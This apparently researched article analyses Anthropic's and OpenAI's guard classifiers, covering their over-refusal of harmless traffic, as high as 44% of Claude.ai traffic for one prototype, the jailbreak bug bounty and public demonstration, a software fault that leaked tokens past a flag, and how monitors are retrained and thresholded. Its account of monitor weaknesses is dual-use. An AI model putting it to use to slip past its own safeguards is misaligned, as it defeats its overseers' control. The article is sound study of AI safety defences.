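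The chemical-weapons guard template that Sharma and colleagues print shows how a guard's instructions can lead to false alarms. It tells the guard to flag information useful for causing widespread harm with chemicals, and also any attempt to teach the model a cipher or a new language, whatever the content. The second rule exists because an output classifier that sees only the answer cannot judge text in a private code. But a schoolgirl who invents a secret alphabet and asks Claude to write back in it breaks this rule, as does a novelist working with Claude on a language for her elves. The users would reasonably consider these flags mistakes, though the developer would count them as correct. The team trained its input classifiers in general to block coded communication, so the prototype very likely had some version of this rule.

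To limit over-flagging, the template also instructs the guard to let a cake recipe pass unless something is obviously strange, even though the recipe could in principle be a disguised weapon recipe.

### The output classifier and its running maximum

The small added layer that gives the output classifier its score at every token is called a value head. The training labels describe whole answers, so the guard has to learn to predict from the first part of an answer how the complete text will turn out. Sharma and colleagues trained it to minimise this loss:

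loss = λ × L_NTP + Σ BCE(y, p_t), summed over all tokens t = 1 to T

The label y is 1 if the whole answer is harmful and 0 if it is harmless, and p_t is the guard's prediction after t tokens. BCE is binary cross-entropy, a penalty that grows quickly as the prediction moves away from the label. For a harmless answer it equals −ln(1 − p_t), which is 0.02 for a prediction of 0.02 and 2.3 for a prediction of 0.9. L_NTP is a language model's ordinary next-word prediction loss, which preserves what the guard has learned about language, and λ sets its weight.

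The prediction p_t can be either of two quantities. One is the score at the current token, s_t. The other is the highest score so far, max(s₁, …, s_t), which is called the cumulative or running maximum. The running maximum matches how the guard operates, because once it has stopped an answer it cannot take the decision back. It is harder to train with, because only the highest-scoring token receives a correction. The team therefore blended the two:

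p_t = (1 − ω) × s_t + ω × max(s₁, …, s_t)

The weight ω starts at 0 and reaches 1 three quarters of the way through training, so the guard first learns from every token and later to avoid stray high scores.

Suppose a harmless answer of 600 tokens scores 0.02 everywhere except for a single 0.9 at token 100. If each token's own score is the prediction, the penalties add up to about 14, only about 2 more than without the peak. If the running maximum is the prediction, every token from token 100 onwards counts as 0.9 and the total is about 1,156. Training with the running maximum therefore penalizes this answer about 80 times as heavily for one isolated false alarm.

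In use, the same maximum can cut off harmless answers. Suppose a gardener asks about castor plants, and the answer mentions that the seeds contain ricin. The score jumps to 0.9 at that word and falls to 0.03 as the sentence goes on to advise keeping the dog away, but the running maximum stays at 0.9. If the threshold is 0.5, the answer stops at "ricin", even though the rest would have been harmless.

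A guard can cut off many harmless answers even if its error rate per token is very low. If each token of a harmless answer had a 0.1% chance of scoring above the threshold, and the tokens were independent, an answer of average length (607 tokens) would be cut off about 46% of the time. Neighbouring tokens are not independent, so the real figure for such a guard would be lower. The closeness to 44% is a coincidence, but the calculation shows that a guard could refuse traffic on that scale while misjudging only one harmless token in 1,000.

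The loss has another weakness, which Cunningham and colleagues gave a year later as a reason for replacing it. Some harmful answers begin harmlessly. Suppose half the training answers that open with a paragraph on laboratory safety go on to something forbidden. During that paragraph, a prediction of 0.5 gives the lowest average loss, even though the paragraph is harmless. If the threshold is below 0.5, the guard then blocks every answer that opens this way.

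*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (He, Sel and colleagues, 2026) blames detectors' reliance on a few high scores for many false alarms in CBRN subjects, where harmless experts use the same vocabulary as attackers. The false alarms persisted even when the training data included a good deal of harmless specialist text. The researchers, several of whom work at Anthropic, then trained a detector to judge an exchange by the average of its eight highest-scoring stretches of 16 tokens, so that one alarming word could not decide the result. At a 1% false-positive rate, it caught about 36% more harmful exchanges than comparable detectors. The experiments used small detectors that read the internal activations of open models, so they are only indirect evidence that the 2024 prototype over-flagged for the same reason.

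Anthropic also gave up some accuracy so it could stop answers midway. In its comparison, a guard that predicted a word, as the input classifier does, outperformed one with a value head on outputs too. Anthropic kept the value head for outputs because it made token-by-token scoring simpler to build.

### What the 44% measured

Sharma and colleagues write that they put robustness first when they designed the prototype and set its thresholds, and that it therefore raised many false alarms and refused roughly 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai. They don't report the sample size, whether the unit was a conversation or a message, or whether the total includes requests that Claude itself would have declined. They also don't divide the refusals between the two guards, so readers can't tell how much the running maximum contributed.

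The prototype must have refused many people whose conversations had nothing to do with weapons science, so its main failing can't have been too much caution with chemists. Most people use a chat service for things like emails, code and homework, and few of those conversations touch on weapons science. Even if one conversation in ten concerned chemistry, biology or nuclear physics, which is a generous estimate, and the classifiers refused all of those, they would still have had to refuse about 38% of the rest to reach 44%.

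The users whose traffic the prototype would have refused probably never noticed. Anthropic had not deployed the system publicly when it recruited testers, and the 44% figure presumably comes from running the classifiers over a sample of traffic. The only people known to have encountered its refusals were the testers Anthropic had invited to attack it.

### The bug bounty

Anthropic announced the test on 8 August 2024 through the Axios article *Anthropic wants to pay hackers to find model flaws*. In *Expanding our model safety bug bounty program*, the company offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak and took applications until 16 August. HackerOne, which runs bug bounty programmes, handled the reports. About 800 people applied, and Claude 3 Opus graded their answers for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, including six it had found in other ways.

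Anthropic gave every participant the same ten CBRN questions, chosen so that the answers would not be dangerous to release. Participants had to find one strategy that would make the guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet answer all ten. Graders scored each answer against a checklist of the technical points that a helpful-only model's answers usually contain, and an answer counted if it earned at least half the helpful-only model's score. Anthropic told participants how the system was built. For most of the programme it also told them which of their answers had passed and allowed one resubmission, which is more help than a real attacker would get.

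Sharma and colleagues count 183 participants as active, meaning that they sent at least 15 queries and the guards blocked them at least three times. The blocking condition is meant to pick out people who were really attacking, but with a guard this strict it excludes very few of those who sent 15 queries. If the guards had refused 44% of harmless queries at random, a person sending 15 of them would have had about a 99% chance of being blocked at least three times.

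The team estimated the hours from usage logs. It divided time into equal slices, counted the slices in which each person sent at least one query, and chose a slice length to match the hours that 69 participants had reported in a survey. The average estimate is 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval from 3,242 to 7,417, and the published "over 3,000" is the low end of that range. The average estimate works out to about 26 hours per active participant. The team acknowledges that people may exaggerate their own hours, so the true total could be lower.

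Participants submitted 113 reports. The team set aside 28 because they were not applicable, attacked the wrong subject or had been replaced by a resubmission, which left 85. No report answered all ten questions even at the half-detail standard, though nine answered more than six. When the team required about as much detail as the helpful-only model gives, no report answered more than five questions, and the most successful participant answered six across all of their reports. One report at first seemed to be a universal jailbreak, but it depended on a software fault that let through up to 128 more tokens after the output classifier had flagged the answer. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

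The developer Simon Willison wrote on his weblog (2025) that he was disappointed Anthropic had asked for a single universal jailbreak, since an attack that worked on only some of the questions would also reveal worrying gaps. The nine reports show that the prototype had such gaps.

Sharma and colleagues could reply with a rough model in which a weapon takes many steps and every step has to succeed. They assume that a novice completes a step 95% of the time with full detail and 50% of the time with half the detail. Based on their best participant's results, they also assume that an attacker facing the guards gets full detail on 60% of steps and half on the rest. The attacker's average chance of completing a step is then 77%. Over ten steps, the guards cut the chance of finishing from about 60% to 7%. Over three steps they cut it only from 86% to 46%, so Willison's objection is stronger for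 shorter dangerous processes. The model also treats the steps as independent, though a real attacker could ask a follow-up question after a failure.

### Replaying the attempts

The team ran a random 10% of the bounty queries against four versions of the system to see what each part contributed. The last row of the table is a calculation added for comparison.

| System | Attempts that succeeded |
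|---|---|
| Helpful-only model, no safety training | about 16% |
| Claude with its usual safety training | about 14% |
| The same, with the input classifier | 2% |
| The same, with both classifiers | 0.5% |
| Claude with its usual safety training, refusing a random 44% of queries | about 8% |

Safety training had almost no effect on these queries. The input classifier did most of the blocking, and the output classifier stopped three quarters of the remaining queries.

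The success rate in the top row is oddly low, since a model with no safety training failed to give a useful answer to 84% of the attempts. Sharma and colleagues suspect that participants had altered the questions so much to get past the guards that the answers no longer had much to do with weapons. If so, the comparison is biased against the guards in one respect, because someone attacking an unguarded Claude would not need to alter the questions so much and would succeed far more than 14% of the time.

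The team did not run a matching test on harmless prompts, so the replay can't show whether the output classifier's extra protection caused only a few of the refusals on Claude.ai or as many as half. A developer deciding whether to keep both guards would need to know that share as much as the 0.5%.

### How much could broad refusal explain?

If a guard refused 44% of queries at random, an attacker with a perfect jailbreak would get all ten questions through on the first try with probability 0.56¹⁰, or about 0.3%. If each of the 113 reports had been one such attempt, the expected number of complete successes would have been about one-third. Under that assumption, it seems that random refusals could have produced the bounty's headline result.

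But participants could try again. Against the random guard, each question takes 1.8 attempts on average, so all ten take about 18 queries. With up to five attempts per question, the attacker gets a complete set of answers about 85% of the time. A real classifier gives the same text the same score each time, so the attacker would have to reword the question between attempts, but a $15,000 prize made that worth doing. Participants spent thousands of hours trying and none got a complete set, so the blocks must have depended on what the queries and answers contained.

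In the replay, refusing 44% of traffic at random would have cut successful attempts from 14% to about 8%, while the two classifiers cut them to 0.5%. Random refusal can account for only a factor of 1.8 in that 28-fold reduction.

This rules out a guard that refuses at random, but not a crude one that refuses anything that sounds like laboratory science or looks disguised. Such a guard would stop all ten questions however often the attacker reworded them, but it would also block a biology student. Every question in the bounty was meant to be refused, so the results cannot distinguish this guard from one that recognises weapons work. That would require the prototype's refusal rate on harmless chemistry and biology, and the team published that kind of figure only for the later chemical-weapons guard.

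Strictness may also have helped indirectly. If participants distorted their questions until even an unprotected model gave poor answers, frequent refusals were probably part of the reason. A more lenient guard that catches the same explicit requests might let an attacker ask more plainly and get better answers.

A retrained version provided the best evidence that the prototype's strictness was mostly unnecessary. It refused about 1.74% of traffic and blocked more of the replayed attempts than the prototype had. But participants had written those attempts to beat the prototype, and nobody had spent two months looking for weak points in the new version.

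Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the prototype's refusal rates were impractically high. They also point out that participants were paid as soon as an answer reached half the detail of a helpful-only model's answer, which gave them little reason to look for stronger attacks. The long human test therefore shows that guards of this kind can resist determined people when the burden on ordinary users is ignored, but not whether they can do so at a refusal rate that users would accept. The closest test of that came in February 2025, when Anthropic opened a public demonstration of a retrained guard and one team found a universal jailbreak within the week.

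## How retraining in early 2025 brought refusals down

Sharma and colleagues built two retrained systems. One screened for all four kinds of CBRN weapon, as the prototype did, and refused about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic. The other screened only for chemical weapons and added 0.38 percentage points to Claude's refusals. Anthropic put the 0.38 figure in the paper's abstract and in its announcement, but the 1.74% is the fair comparison with the prototype's 44%, because guards that screen for one kind of weapon have fewer subjects on which to flag harmless messages.

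| | Prototype | Retrained CBRN guards | Chemical-weapons guards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons covered | all CBRN | all CBRN | chemical only |
| Model the guards started from | Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Claude 3.5 Haiku | Claude 3.5 Haiku, after pretraining only |
| Refusals on Claude.ai | about 44% of traffic | about 1.74% of traffic | 0.38 points added |
| Attack evidence | two months of paid attacks | replay of attempts on the prototype | synthetic attacks |

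Refusals fell from 44% to 1.74%, a factor of about 25. Most of the gap between 1.74% and 0.38% may reflect how many kinds of weapon the guards covered. If Anthropic had built four pairs of guards, one for each kind of weapon, and each had added 0.38 points without overlap, the total would have been about 1.5 points. The real shares would be uneven, since people presumably ask a chatbot about biology much more often than about radioactive material. The two figures may also measure slightly different things. Sharma and colleagues call the 1.74% a false-positive rate, but they don't say whether it includes requests that Claude would have refused without a guard.

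The evidence that the retrained CBRN guards were as strong as the prototype is weaker than the evidence on refusals. It comes from replaying the bounty attempts, which Sharma and colleagues warn may not be fully representative because nobody attacked these guards directly. In an appendix, they claim only that the two systems were equally robust. Even a tie on the replay would be weaker evidence than it sounds, since a new guard that was equally weak, but in different places, would still stop some attempts written against the old one.

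### A written list of harmless topics

The team retrained the guards using a much longer description of what to allow. Its published list for the chemical-weapons guards names about forty kinds of harmless chemistry, including fireworks and their colours, wastewater treatment, perfume and the reactions in a car's catalytic converter. A single line about perfume could turn into many training examples labelled harmless.

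The list also contains crimes that have nothing to do with chemical weapons, including hacking into hospitals, running a Ponzi scheme, planning an assassination and "creating a bomb". Anthropic did not consider these crimes harmless, but it gave the guards the single job of detecting chemical weapons content and left other harms to Claude's own safety training. A guard trained only on forbidden chemistry and pleasant small talk may learn to give anything sinister a high score, and would then flag crime novelists as well as people trying to make poisons.

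The remaining entries are everyday requests, such as making a sandwich or writing a film review. Several use words from the forbidden list in an innocent sense, as in access to a college laboratory, release systems for a computer program, the purification of natural gas, or better concentration at work. They probably serve the same purpose as the harmless sentences that Li and Liu built around their detector's trigger words, which taught the detector not to flag a sentence just because it contains one of those words.

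To measure what the list contributed, the team trained the chemical-weapons guards again without the examples generated from it. These guards still learned from a fixed pool of harmless text that contractors had supplied. Including the list's examples improved robustness, measured as the true-positive rate at a fixed false-positive rate, by over 40%. Sharma and colleagues don't say in the text whether that is 40 percentage points or a relative gain of 40%.

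Training a guard on harmless examples helps it catch more harm because the developer can then lower the threshold, the score above which the guard flags a prompt. Suppose the developer allows five false alarms per 1,000 harmless prompts, and ten of those prompts are perfume questions that score 0.8. The threshold then has to be at least 0.8, so harmful requests that score 0.7 get through. If training on perfume questions reduces their scores to 0.1, the developer can lower the threshold to perhaps 0.5 and catch the harmful requests without adding false alarms.

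A developer could instead use the same improvement to reduce false alarms while keeping the catch rate unchanged. Sharma and colleagues report only the gain in catch rate, so the number of refusals on Claude.ai that the list eliminated is unknown.

The team also removed the list's three groups (harmless chemistry, harmful requests outside chemistry, harmless requests outside chemistry) one at a time. Each removal made the guards worse, especially the output classifier, and no single group mattered most for both guards. A list that covers only the guard's own subject would evidently be less effective.

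In preliminary experiments, the team also used the list to correct mistakes. It added harmless categories that one version of the guard refused too often, then retrained the guard. False positives fell, though the paper gives no figures. A developer with access to live traffic could repeat this process indefinitely.

### The other changes

The team fine-tuned Claude 3.5 Haiku as a guard on subsets of its training data, and the versions trained on more data caught substantially more attacks at the same false-positive rate. Using more transformations, which automatically rewrite each example into other languages and styles, also generally helped. The team ran that experiment with only a quarter of the training data, so the effect at full scale could be smaller or larger.

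The starting model also made a difference. Sharma and colleagues trained the same guard from three versions of Haiku: one with pretraining only, one with Anthropic's usual training to be helpful, honest and harmless, and one with further training to be purely helpful. The pretrained version did best for both the input and the output classifier. The researchers suggest that safety training leaves a model with a notion of harm that can differ from the constitution's. For example, the model may treat every discussion of explosives as dangerous, when the constitution forbids only those connected with chemical weapons. It would then wrongly flag a quarry manager's question about blasting.

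This explanation fits the safety-trained version better than the purely helpful one, which had learned to answer everything but still did worse than the pretrained model. Perhaps any training after pretraining makes a model harder to change.

In a test on five model sizes from the Claude 3 Sonnet series, larger guards caught more attacks at a fixed false-positive rate. Anthropic nevertheless moved the retrained guards from Claude 3.5 Sonnet to the smaller Haiku to save computing costs. The other improvements more than made up for the weaker base model, and refusals fell 25-fold.

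The remaining change, leaving out noisy material from automated red teaming, applied only to the chemical-weapons guards. The retrained CBRN guards kept that material, which the team found improved their performance. Dropping it therefore can't explain any of the fall from 44% to 1.74%, though it may have contributed to the 0.38%.

| Change | Retrained CBRN guards | Chemical-weapons guards | Tested on its own? |
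|---|---|---|---|
| Longer list of harmless topics | apparently | yes | yes |
| More training data | apparently | yes | yes |
| More transformations | apparently | yes | yes, on a quarter of the data |
| Pretrained-only starting model | not stated | yes | yes |
| Cheaper starting model | yes | yes | only as a general test of size |
| Automated red-teaming data removed | no | yes | preliminary experiments, no figures |
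| New fine-tuning settings | apparently | yes | no |
| New thresholds | apparently | yes | no |

"Apparently" appears in the table because Sharma and colleagues say only in general terms that the retrained CBRN guards used the same methodology as the chemical-weapons guards. They don't list the individual changes to the CBRN guards.

The separate tests all measure the share of attacks caught at a fixed false-positive rate, mostly on guards against chemical weapons. None of them starts from the prototype, changes one thing and counts refusals on Claude.ai. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that they have not validated every recommendation in controlled experiments. There is reasonable evidence that several of the changes help, but a developer who wants to copy the 25-fold reduction cannot tell how much each one contributed.

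### Choosing the thresholds

Changing the thresholds alone, without retraining, might have reduced the refusal rate substantially. Anthropic had prioritized robustness for the prototype. For the chemical-weapons guards, it looked for the pair of thresholds that caught the most attacks while staying within three limits on refusals: an increase of half a percentage point on multi-turn WildChat conversations, a total rate of 5% on single-turn ones, and an increase of five percentage points on OR-Bench.

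The team has to search over pairs of thresholds because the two guards share one limit on false alarms. Suppose each guard flags 3 of 1,000 harmless conversations, and one of those conversations is flagged by both. The system then blocks 5, which is exactly the limit of half a percentage point. If the team raises the output threshold until that guard flags only one conversation, it can lower the input threshold. Whether this is worthwhile depends on which guard catches more attacks for each extra false alarm, which the team finds out by trying different pairs.

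The 5% limit for single-turn conversations covers the whole system, so the guards can add fewer refusals if the model they protect refuses more by itself. If Claude alone refused 4% of those prompts, the guards could add only one percentage point. An operator who put the same guards around a more cautious model would have to raise their thresholds to stay within the limit.

The 0.38-point result on Claude.ai is about what one would expect from a procedure that allows up to 0.5 points on similar conversations. A limit of 0.2 points would probably have lowered it but let more attacks succeed. The paper doesn't report what the guards would have caught under tighter limits.

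Raising the threshold on an unchanged guard reduces both false alarms and correct detections. The retrained CBRN guards refused far less traffic than the prototype and, in the replay, let through no more attacks. If the replay is even roughly fair, the new thresholds can't fully explain the drop in refusals, and retraining must have made the guards better at telling harmful text from harmless text. The team doesn't report rerunning the prototype with the new thresholds, which would have shown how much of the drop they explain.

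The researchers compared the chemical-weapons guards with a simpler alternative, an ordinary Claude 3.5 Sonnet prompted to act as the guard. They tried it without examples, with step-by-step reasoning and with 32 worked examples. The fine-tuned Haiku guards added the fewest refusals, stopped the most attacks and cost the least to run. They still added an estimated 23.7% to the cost of each conversation, based on Anthropic's published prices. Most of that expense comes from reading the user's input, since inputs in the sample were about thirty times as long as answers.

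### Nineteen conversations in 5,000

The 0.38-point rise was measured on 5,000 conversations chosen at random from users of Claude.ai's Free and Pro plans. In its post, Anthropic calls the rise, 19 extra refusals, not statistically significant, but the data don't support the conclusion that the guards may have added none.

The error bars in the paper treat each system's refusal rate as a separate proportion. To compare two proportions from independent samples, a statistician would combine their standard errors:

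SE = √( p₁(1 − p₁)/n + p₂(1 − p₂)/n )

Suppose Claude refused 2% of the conversations without guards and 2.38% with them. The standard error of the difference is then about 0.29 points, and the 95% interval for the increase runs from −0.19 to +0.95 points. The interval includes zero, so the increase is not statistically significant. The same 0.38-point increase would also not be significant if the unguarded model's refusal rate were anything above about 0.8%.

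But the two systems saw the same 5,000 conversations. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024), which Anthropic published three months before the announcement, advised researchers to compare such systems item by item. Most of the uncertainty in the formula above comes from chance variation in how many refusable requests the sample contains. That variation is identical for both systems, so comparing their results on each conversation cancels it out.

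Here the item-by-item comparison is especially simple, because a guard can only add refusals. It cannot make Claude answer a request that Claude has declined. For each conversation the difference is therefore either 0 (no change) or 1 (the guard blocked an answer), and the standard error depends only on the average difference d:

SE = √( d(1 − d)/n ) = √( 0.0038 × 0.9962 / 5,000 ) ≈ 0.087 points

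This is less than a third of the earlier figure, and the measured increase is more than four times its standard error.

McNemar's test, the standard method for paired yes-or-no outcomes, leads to the same conclusion. It ignores the conversations that both systems treated alike and checks whether the others split evenly between the two directions of change. Here 19 conversations changed from answered to refused and none changed the other way. If both directions were equally likely, a split at least that lopsided would have a probability of about one in 260,000. Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake (2013), in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data*, consider the exact version used here overly cautious, so a less cautious version would strengthen the result.

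This argument assumes that the team generated one answer per conversation and then checked whether the guards would have blocked it. Sharma and colleagues describe doing this for a set of chemistry conversations, and it would be the natural procedure for the 5,000 as well. If they instead generated fresh answers for each system, Claude might have refused some requests the first time and answered them the second, and the increase of 19 would be a net figure. If 57 conversations had changed one way and 38 the other, for example, the increase would fall just short of statistical significance.

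One blocked harmless conversation is enough to show that the guards add refusals, so the useful question is how many they add. For 19 added refusals in 5,000 conversations, the 95% confidence interval is about 0.23% to 0.59%, or 2,300 to 5,900 per million conversations. Even the low end is more than four times the 0.05% that Cunningham and colleagues reported a year later, although they counted queries rather than conversations.

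Nearly all of the 19 were probably false alarms. If 20 conversations in a million concern real weapons work, as in the earlier illustration, a sample of 5,000 would contain 0.1 such conversations on average. The paper doesn't mention anyone reading the 19 to see what had triggered the guards, which would have been a quick way to extend the list of harmless topics.

Anthropic later dropped the suggestion that the rise might be noise. In *next generation constitutional classifiers*, it lists the 0.38% increase among the system's drawbacks and acknowledges that it frustrated users more. Cunningham and colleagues say that the increase and the computation the system required limited where it could be deployed.

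### Where refusals stayed high

A low average refusal rate can hide a high rate in a small group, such as chemists when the guards target chemical weapons. In 1,000 chemistry conversations from WildChat, the guards blocked 34 on top of the 36 that Claude refused by itself. The team drew these conversations, half of them single-turn, from those that Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged with at least 99% confidence to be requests for chemistry information. The 95% interval for the added share is roughly 2.4% to 4.7%, so even allowing for the small sample, the increase was several times larger than in general traffic.

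Some of those 34 blocks may have been correct. The main text describes the conversations as benign, but the filter described in the appendix checks only whether someone is asking about chemistry. A public log of a million conversations probably contains a few chemistry requests that any guard should block.

Chemistry conversations also can't account for the whole increase in refusals. If the guards blocked 3.4% of chemistry conversations and nothing else, chemistry would have to make up 11% of Claude.ai traffic to raise overall refusals by 0.38 points. That seems far too much for a general chat service. If the true share were 2%, chemistry would account for less than a fifth of the added refusals. The rest must have come from other conversations, perhaps because of the rule against ciphers and invented languages, which the chemical-weapons guards enforced whatever the subject.

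The rate rose much further on harder questions, from 1.50% on MMLU's chemistry questions to 26.05% on GPQA's graduate-level ones. At those rates, a doctoral student checking the product of a four-step synthesis would be about 17 times as likely to be refused as an undergraduate revising for an exam.

Sharma and colleagues attribute the gap to the guard's limited grasp of advanced chemistry and expect it to shrink as models improve. They support this with a test in which larger guards generally had lower false-positive rates on both benchmarks when each guard caught 20% of harmful text. The deployed thresholds were meant to stop about 95% of attacks. At a 20% catch rate, a guard flags only the cases it is most confident about. The trend may hold at stricter settings, but this test didn't cover them.

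Another possible explanation is the list of harmless topics. Its entries on teaching stop at high-school procedures, and most of the others concern familiar products and industries. It includes chromatography and nanomaterials but not research-level synthesis, while the forbidden list has many entries on synthesis and purification. A guard trained on these two lists would have seen advanced laboratory chemistry mostly in harmful examples, and so may have learned to flag it. If this is part of the cause, adding graduate-level categories to the harmless list could help sooner and with fewer resources than a larger guard.

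The limits used to set the thresholds were unlikely to reveal the problem. Suppose one conversation in 1,000 involves chemistry as hard as GPQA's. Blocking 26% of those conversations would raise the overall refusal rate by only 0.026 percentage points, well within the half-point budget, and blocking all of them would raise it by 0.1. The five-point limit on OR-Bench was generous, and that benchmark is not designed to represent working scientists. A fourth limit, on a set of advanced scientific questions, would have forced the team either to fix the guard's over-flagging of chemistry or to report how many more attacks the guard would miss if they did.

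### The public demonstration of February 2025

From 3 to 10 February 2025, Anthropic let anyone try to get past the retrained guards meant to stop a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet from answering questions about chemical weapons. Participants had to get detailed answers to eight questions. According to Anthropic's post, 13,960 people had more than 800,000 chats. Anthropic based its main figures on the 339 people who passed at least one question. They accounted for over 300,000 chats and an estimated 3,700 hours, or about 11 hours each.

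Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did on the sixth and seventh. Anthropic judged one of their strategies a universal jailbreak and another a borderline case, and it paid the four a total of $55,000. It had announced prizes only on the third day, so some of the strongest participants may have started late.

The demonstration of the retrained system produced one universal jailbreak, while the bounty on the much stricter prototype had produced none in an estimated 4,720 hours. That difference is very weak evidence that Anthropic gave up security to reduce refusals. If both systems had been equally hard to break, a single universal jailbreak would have had about a 44% chance of occurring in the demonstration, in proportion to the hours spent on each. The four complete passes are stronger evidence, because under the same assumption all four would have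 occurred in the demonstration only about 4% of the time.

Even this second calculation compares two different tests, so the demonstration could have been easier to win with equally strong guards. The demonstration had eight questions, all about one kind of weapon, while the bounty had ten. Its automatic grader told participants at once whether an answer passed, while most bounty participants got a single round of feedback on a written report. The grader also had faults. It declined to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of those for the fourth question, and Anthropic calculated that running it again would have changed the outcome for 0.26% of all submissions.

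Anthropic published no refusal rate for harmless questions from the week, so the 800,000 chats add nothing to what is known about over-flagging. It left the guards unchanged all week so that everyone had the same target. It pointed out that in a live product it could watch for users who repeatedly set off the guards, investigate them, and retrain the guards when it found a weakness.

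## Guard classifiers in live products during 2025

In May 2025 Anthropic put guard classifiers around Claude Opus 4, a model on general sale. OpenAI did the same in July for ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that browses the web and carries out tasks. False alarms could now interrupt paying customers' work. Both companies reported at length how well their guards caught harmful requests, but neither published the share of live traffic the guards stopped by mistake.

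### What Anthropic's guards were for

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out which protections a model needs before release. AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) is the level for models that could significantly help people with basic scientific training to make or use CBRN weapons. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company had not determined whether Opus 4 was that capable but could not rule it out. It therefore applied the protections as a precaution and said it might later withdraw them. As a result, customers faced false alarms from classifiers that the model may not have needed.

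Anthropic designed the guards to block long, detailed help, not single facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula of sarin. Yet it adds that the protections "often do prevent" access to such facts, while in its shorter public announcement it writes only that they may do so incidentally. Refusing a pupil who asks for the formula is therefore a false alarm even by Anthropic's own account of what the protections are for.

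The example is also odd because sarin is a chemical weapon, and a footnote in the longer report limits the first guards to biological weapons. Either Claude's own safety training produces those refusals or the guards flagged text outside their subject. The footnote also means that the 0.38-point figure for the chemical-weapons guards can't be assumed to apply to Opus 4. Biology is probably a much more common topic in a chat service than weapons-related chemistry, since it includes medicine, diet and a lot of homework.

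Anthropic had also changed the constitution, which now sorted uses of the model into prohibited ones, clearly permissible ones, and ones that "could be permissible" but relate to the threats in question. Much of a microbiologist's daily work falls into the last group. Anthropic does not explain how the guards treat uses in that group.

### Anthropic's evidence on false alarms

Anthropic calls false positives inevitable but reports that it cut them significantly between research and production, and it expects them to affect only a narrow range of traffic. It gives no false-positive rate, although it can measure one through its offline monitoring, in which slower, more accurate classifiers review conversations afterwards.

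The companion document, Anthropic's *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025), reports that Anthropic set a lower false-positive target than it had for the guards in the February demonstration, and used smaller classifiers. It warns that the deployed system might be less robust as a result. However, the release candidate blocked 98.3% of attacks saved from the 2024 bug bounty, compared with 93.1% for the earlier system that had withstood that bounty. This result agrees with the earlier replay and has the same weakness, because people had written those attacks to beat the older guards.

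Anthropic also ran the guards on two public sets of biology questions. They blocked 64.6% of WMDP, a set of questions used as a proxy for dangerous knowledge, and 72.3% of the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), which asks about troubleshooting virology lab work. Anthropic offers both numbers as evidence of broad coverage, though it notes that neither set contains the questions that matter most for its threat model, because their developers left out hazardous material. Counting every block as a success could hide over-flagging, since a virologist whose cell culture has failed asks questions very like those in the VCT. If the guards treated her questions as they did the test's, they would block nearly three in four.

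One experiment measured how retraining a guard against new jailbreaks affects over-flagging. Anthropic can have a language model write many variations of a newly reported jailbreak and then retrain the guard on them, which takes 30 to 40 minutes plus an hour or two of evaluation. It tested this method on about 16,000 prompts from earlier red-teaming, training on variations of the older half and testing on the newer half. The attack success rate fell from 11% to 0.53%, but the share of harmless graduate-level biology questions in GPQA that the guard flagged rose from 17.9% to 21.5%.

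Anthropic attributes the increase to heavier blocking of general biology and expects that more examples of harmless advanced biology would reverse it. That is plausible, since the longer list of harmless topics had helped the chemical-weapons guards so much. Without such examples, a company that patches its guard after every new jailbreak could make it slightly worse for biologists each time. Even before the increase, the rate was 17.9%, not far below the 26% that the chemical-weapons guards had flagged on graduate-level chemistry.

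### Exemptions for vetted users

Customers whose work the guards obstruct can apply to Anthropic for exemptions from certain classifier actions. Staff vet each applicant by hand, checking that the organisation is legitimate, has basic security measures and has kept to Anthropic's usage policy. Anthropic continues to monitor approved customers and can turn the guards back on.

Anthropic says the exemptions also improve security. It argues that few people have a reason to look for jailbreaks, because the guards cover a small number of uses and anyone with a legitimate need can apply for an exemption. By the same reasoning, over-flagging weakens security, because a biologist who is blocked every day and can't get an exemption has a reason to look for a workaround and share it with colleagues.

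Many biologists probably could not get an exemption from Anthropic's classifiers, because Anthropic limited exemptions to organisations with which it had an established relationship. A pharmaceutical company could easily meet that condition, but a doctoral student paying for her own subscription could not, and neither could a small laboratory that had never bought anything from Anthropic. Anthropic also had a reason to keep the list short, since someone could steal an exempt customer's access key.

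### OpenAI's two-tier monitors

OpenAI decided to treat ChatGPT agent as highly capable in biology and chemistry, also as a precaution. The agent's guards form a simple cascade. A fast topic classifier checks whether a passage concerns biology. If it does, a slower reasoning model checks whether the passage is too dangerous to show the user. The cascade covers all of the agent's traffic, including the user's messages, the agent's calls to outside tools and the final answer.

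The reasoning model sorts text into three categories. Weaponization covers help with no likely legitimate use, such as evading the screening of DNA orders. Low-risk dual use covers general explanations. High-risk dual use covers any meaningful help with designing, modifying, propagating or stabilising a self-replicating biological agent. OpenAI acknowledges in the agent's system card that this last category "could include beneficial purposes such as vaccines". OpenAI also trained the agent's own model never to give detailed, actionable help on dual-use topics. A vaccine researcher who asks how to keep a virus stable in storage can therefore have her answer blocked even when the reasoning model applies OpenAI's categories correctly.

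The same card gives test results for both parts:

| Part | What it decides | Recall | Precision | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Topic classifier | biology or not | 96.0% | 73.7% | text resembling production traffic, labelled automatically |
| Reasoning monitor | dangerous biology or not | 83.8% | 64.7% | deliberately hard cases, labelled by biology experts |

A wrong flag from the topic classifier has little effect on the user, because it only triggers a second check. OpenAI set the classifier's threshold to catch at least 95% of biology text, and about a quarter of the text it flagged was not biology. If biology made up 5% of traffic, the classifier would flag about 6.5% of all text, including about 1.8% of non-biology text.

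The reasoning monitor's errors reach the user. About 35% of its flags in the test were wrong, but that isn't the share of harmless biology it blocks. The false-positive rate can be recovered from recall and precision only if the share π of test items that deserved a flag is known:

false-positive rate = recall × (1 − precision) / precision × π / (1 − π)

OpenAI does not publish what share of the test items were dangerous. If half were, the monitor flagged about 46% of the harmless ones; if a quarter were, it flagged about 15%. OpenAI filled the test with jailbreaks that had fooled an earlier version and with borderline cases between high and low risk, so the rate on ordinary biology questions should be well below either figure, though by an unknown amount.

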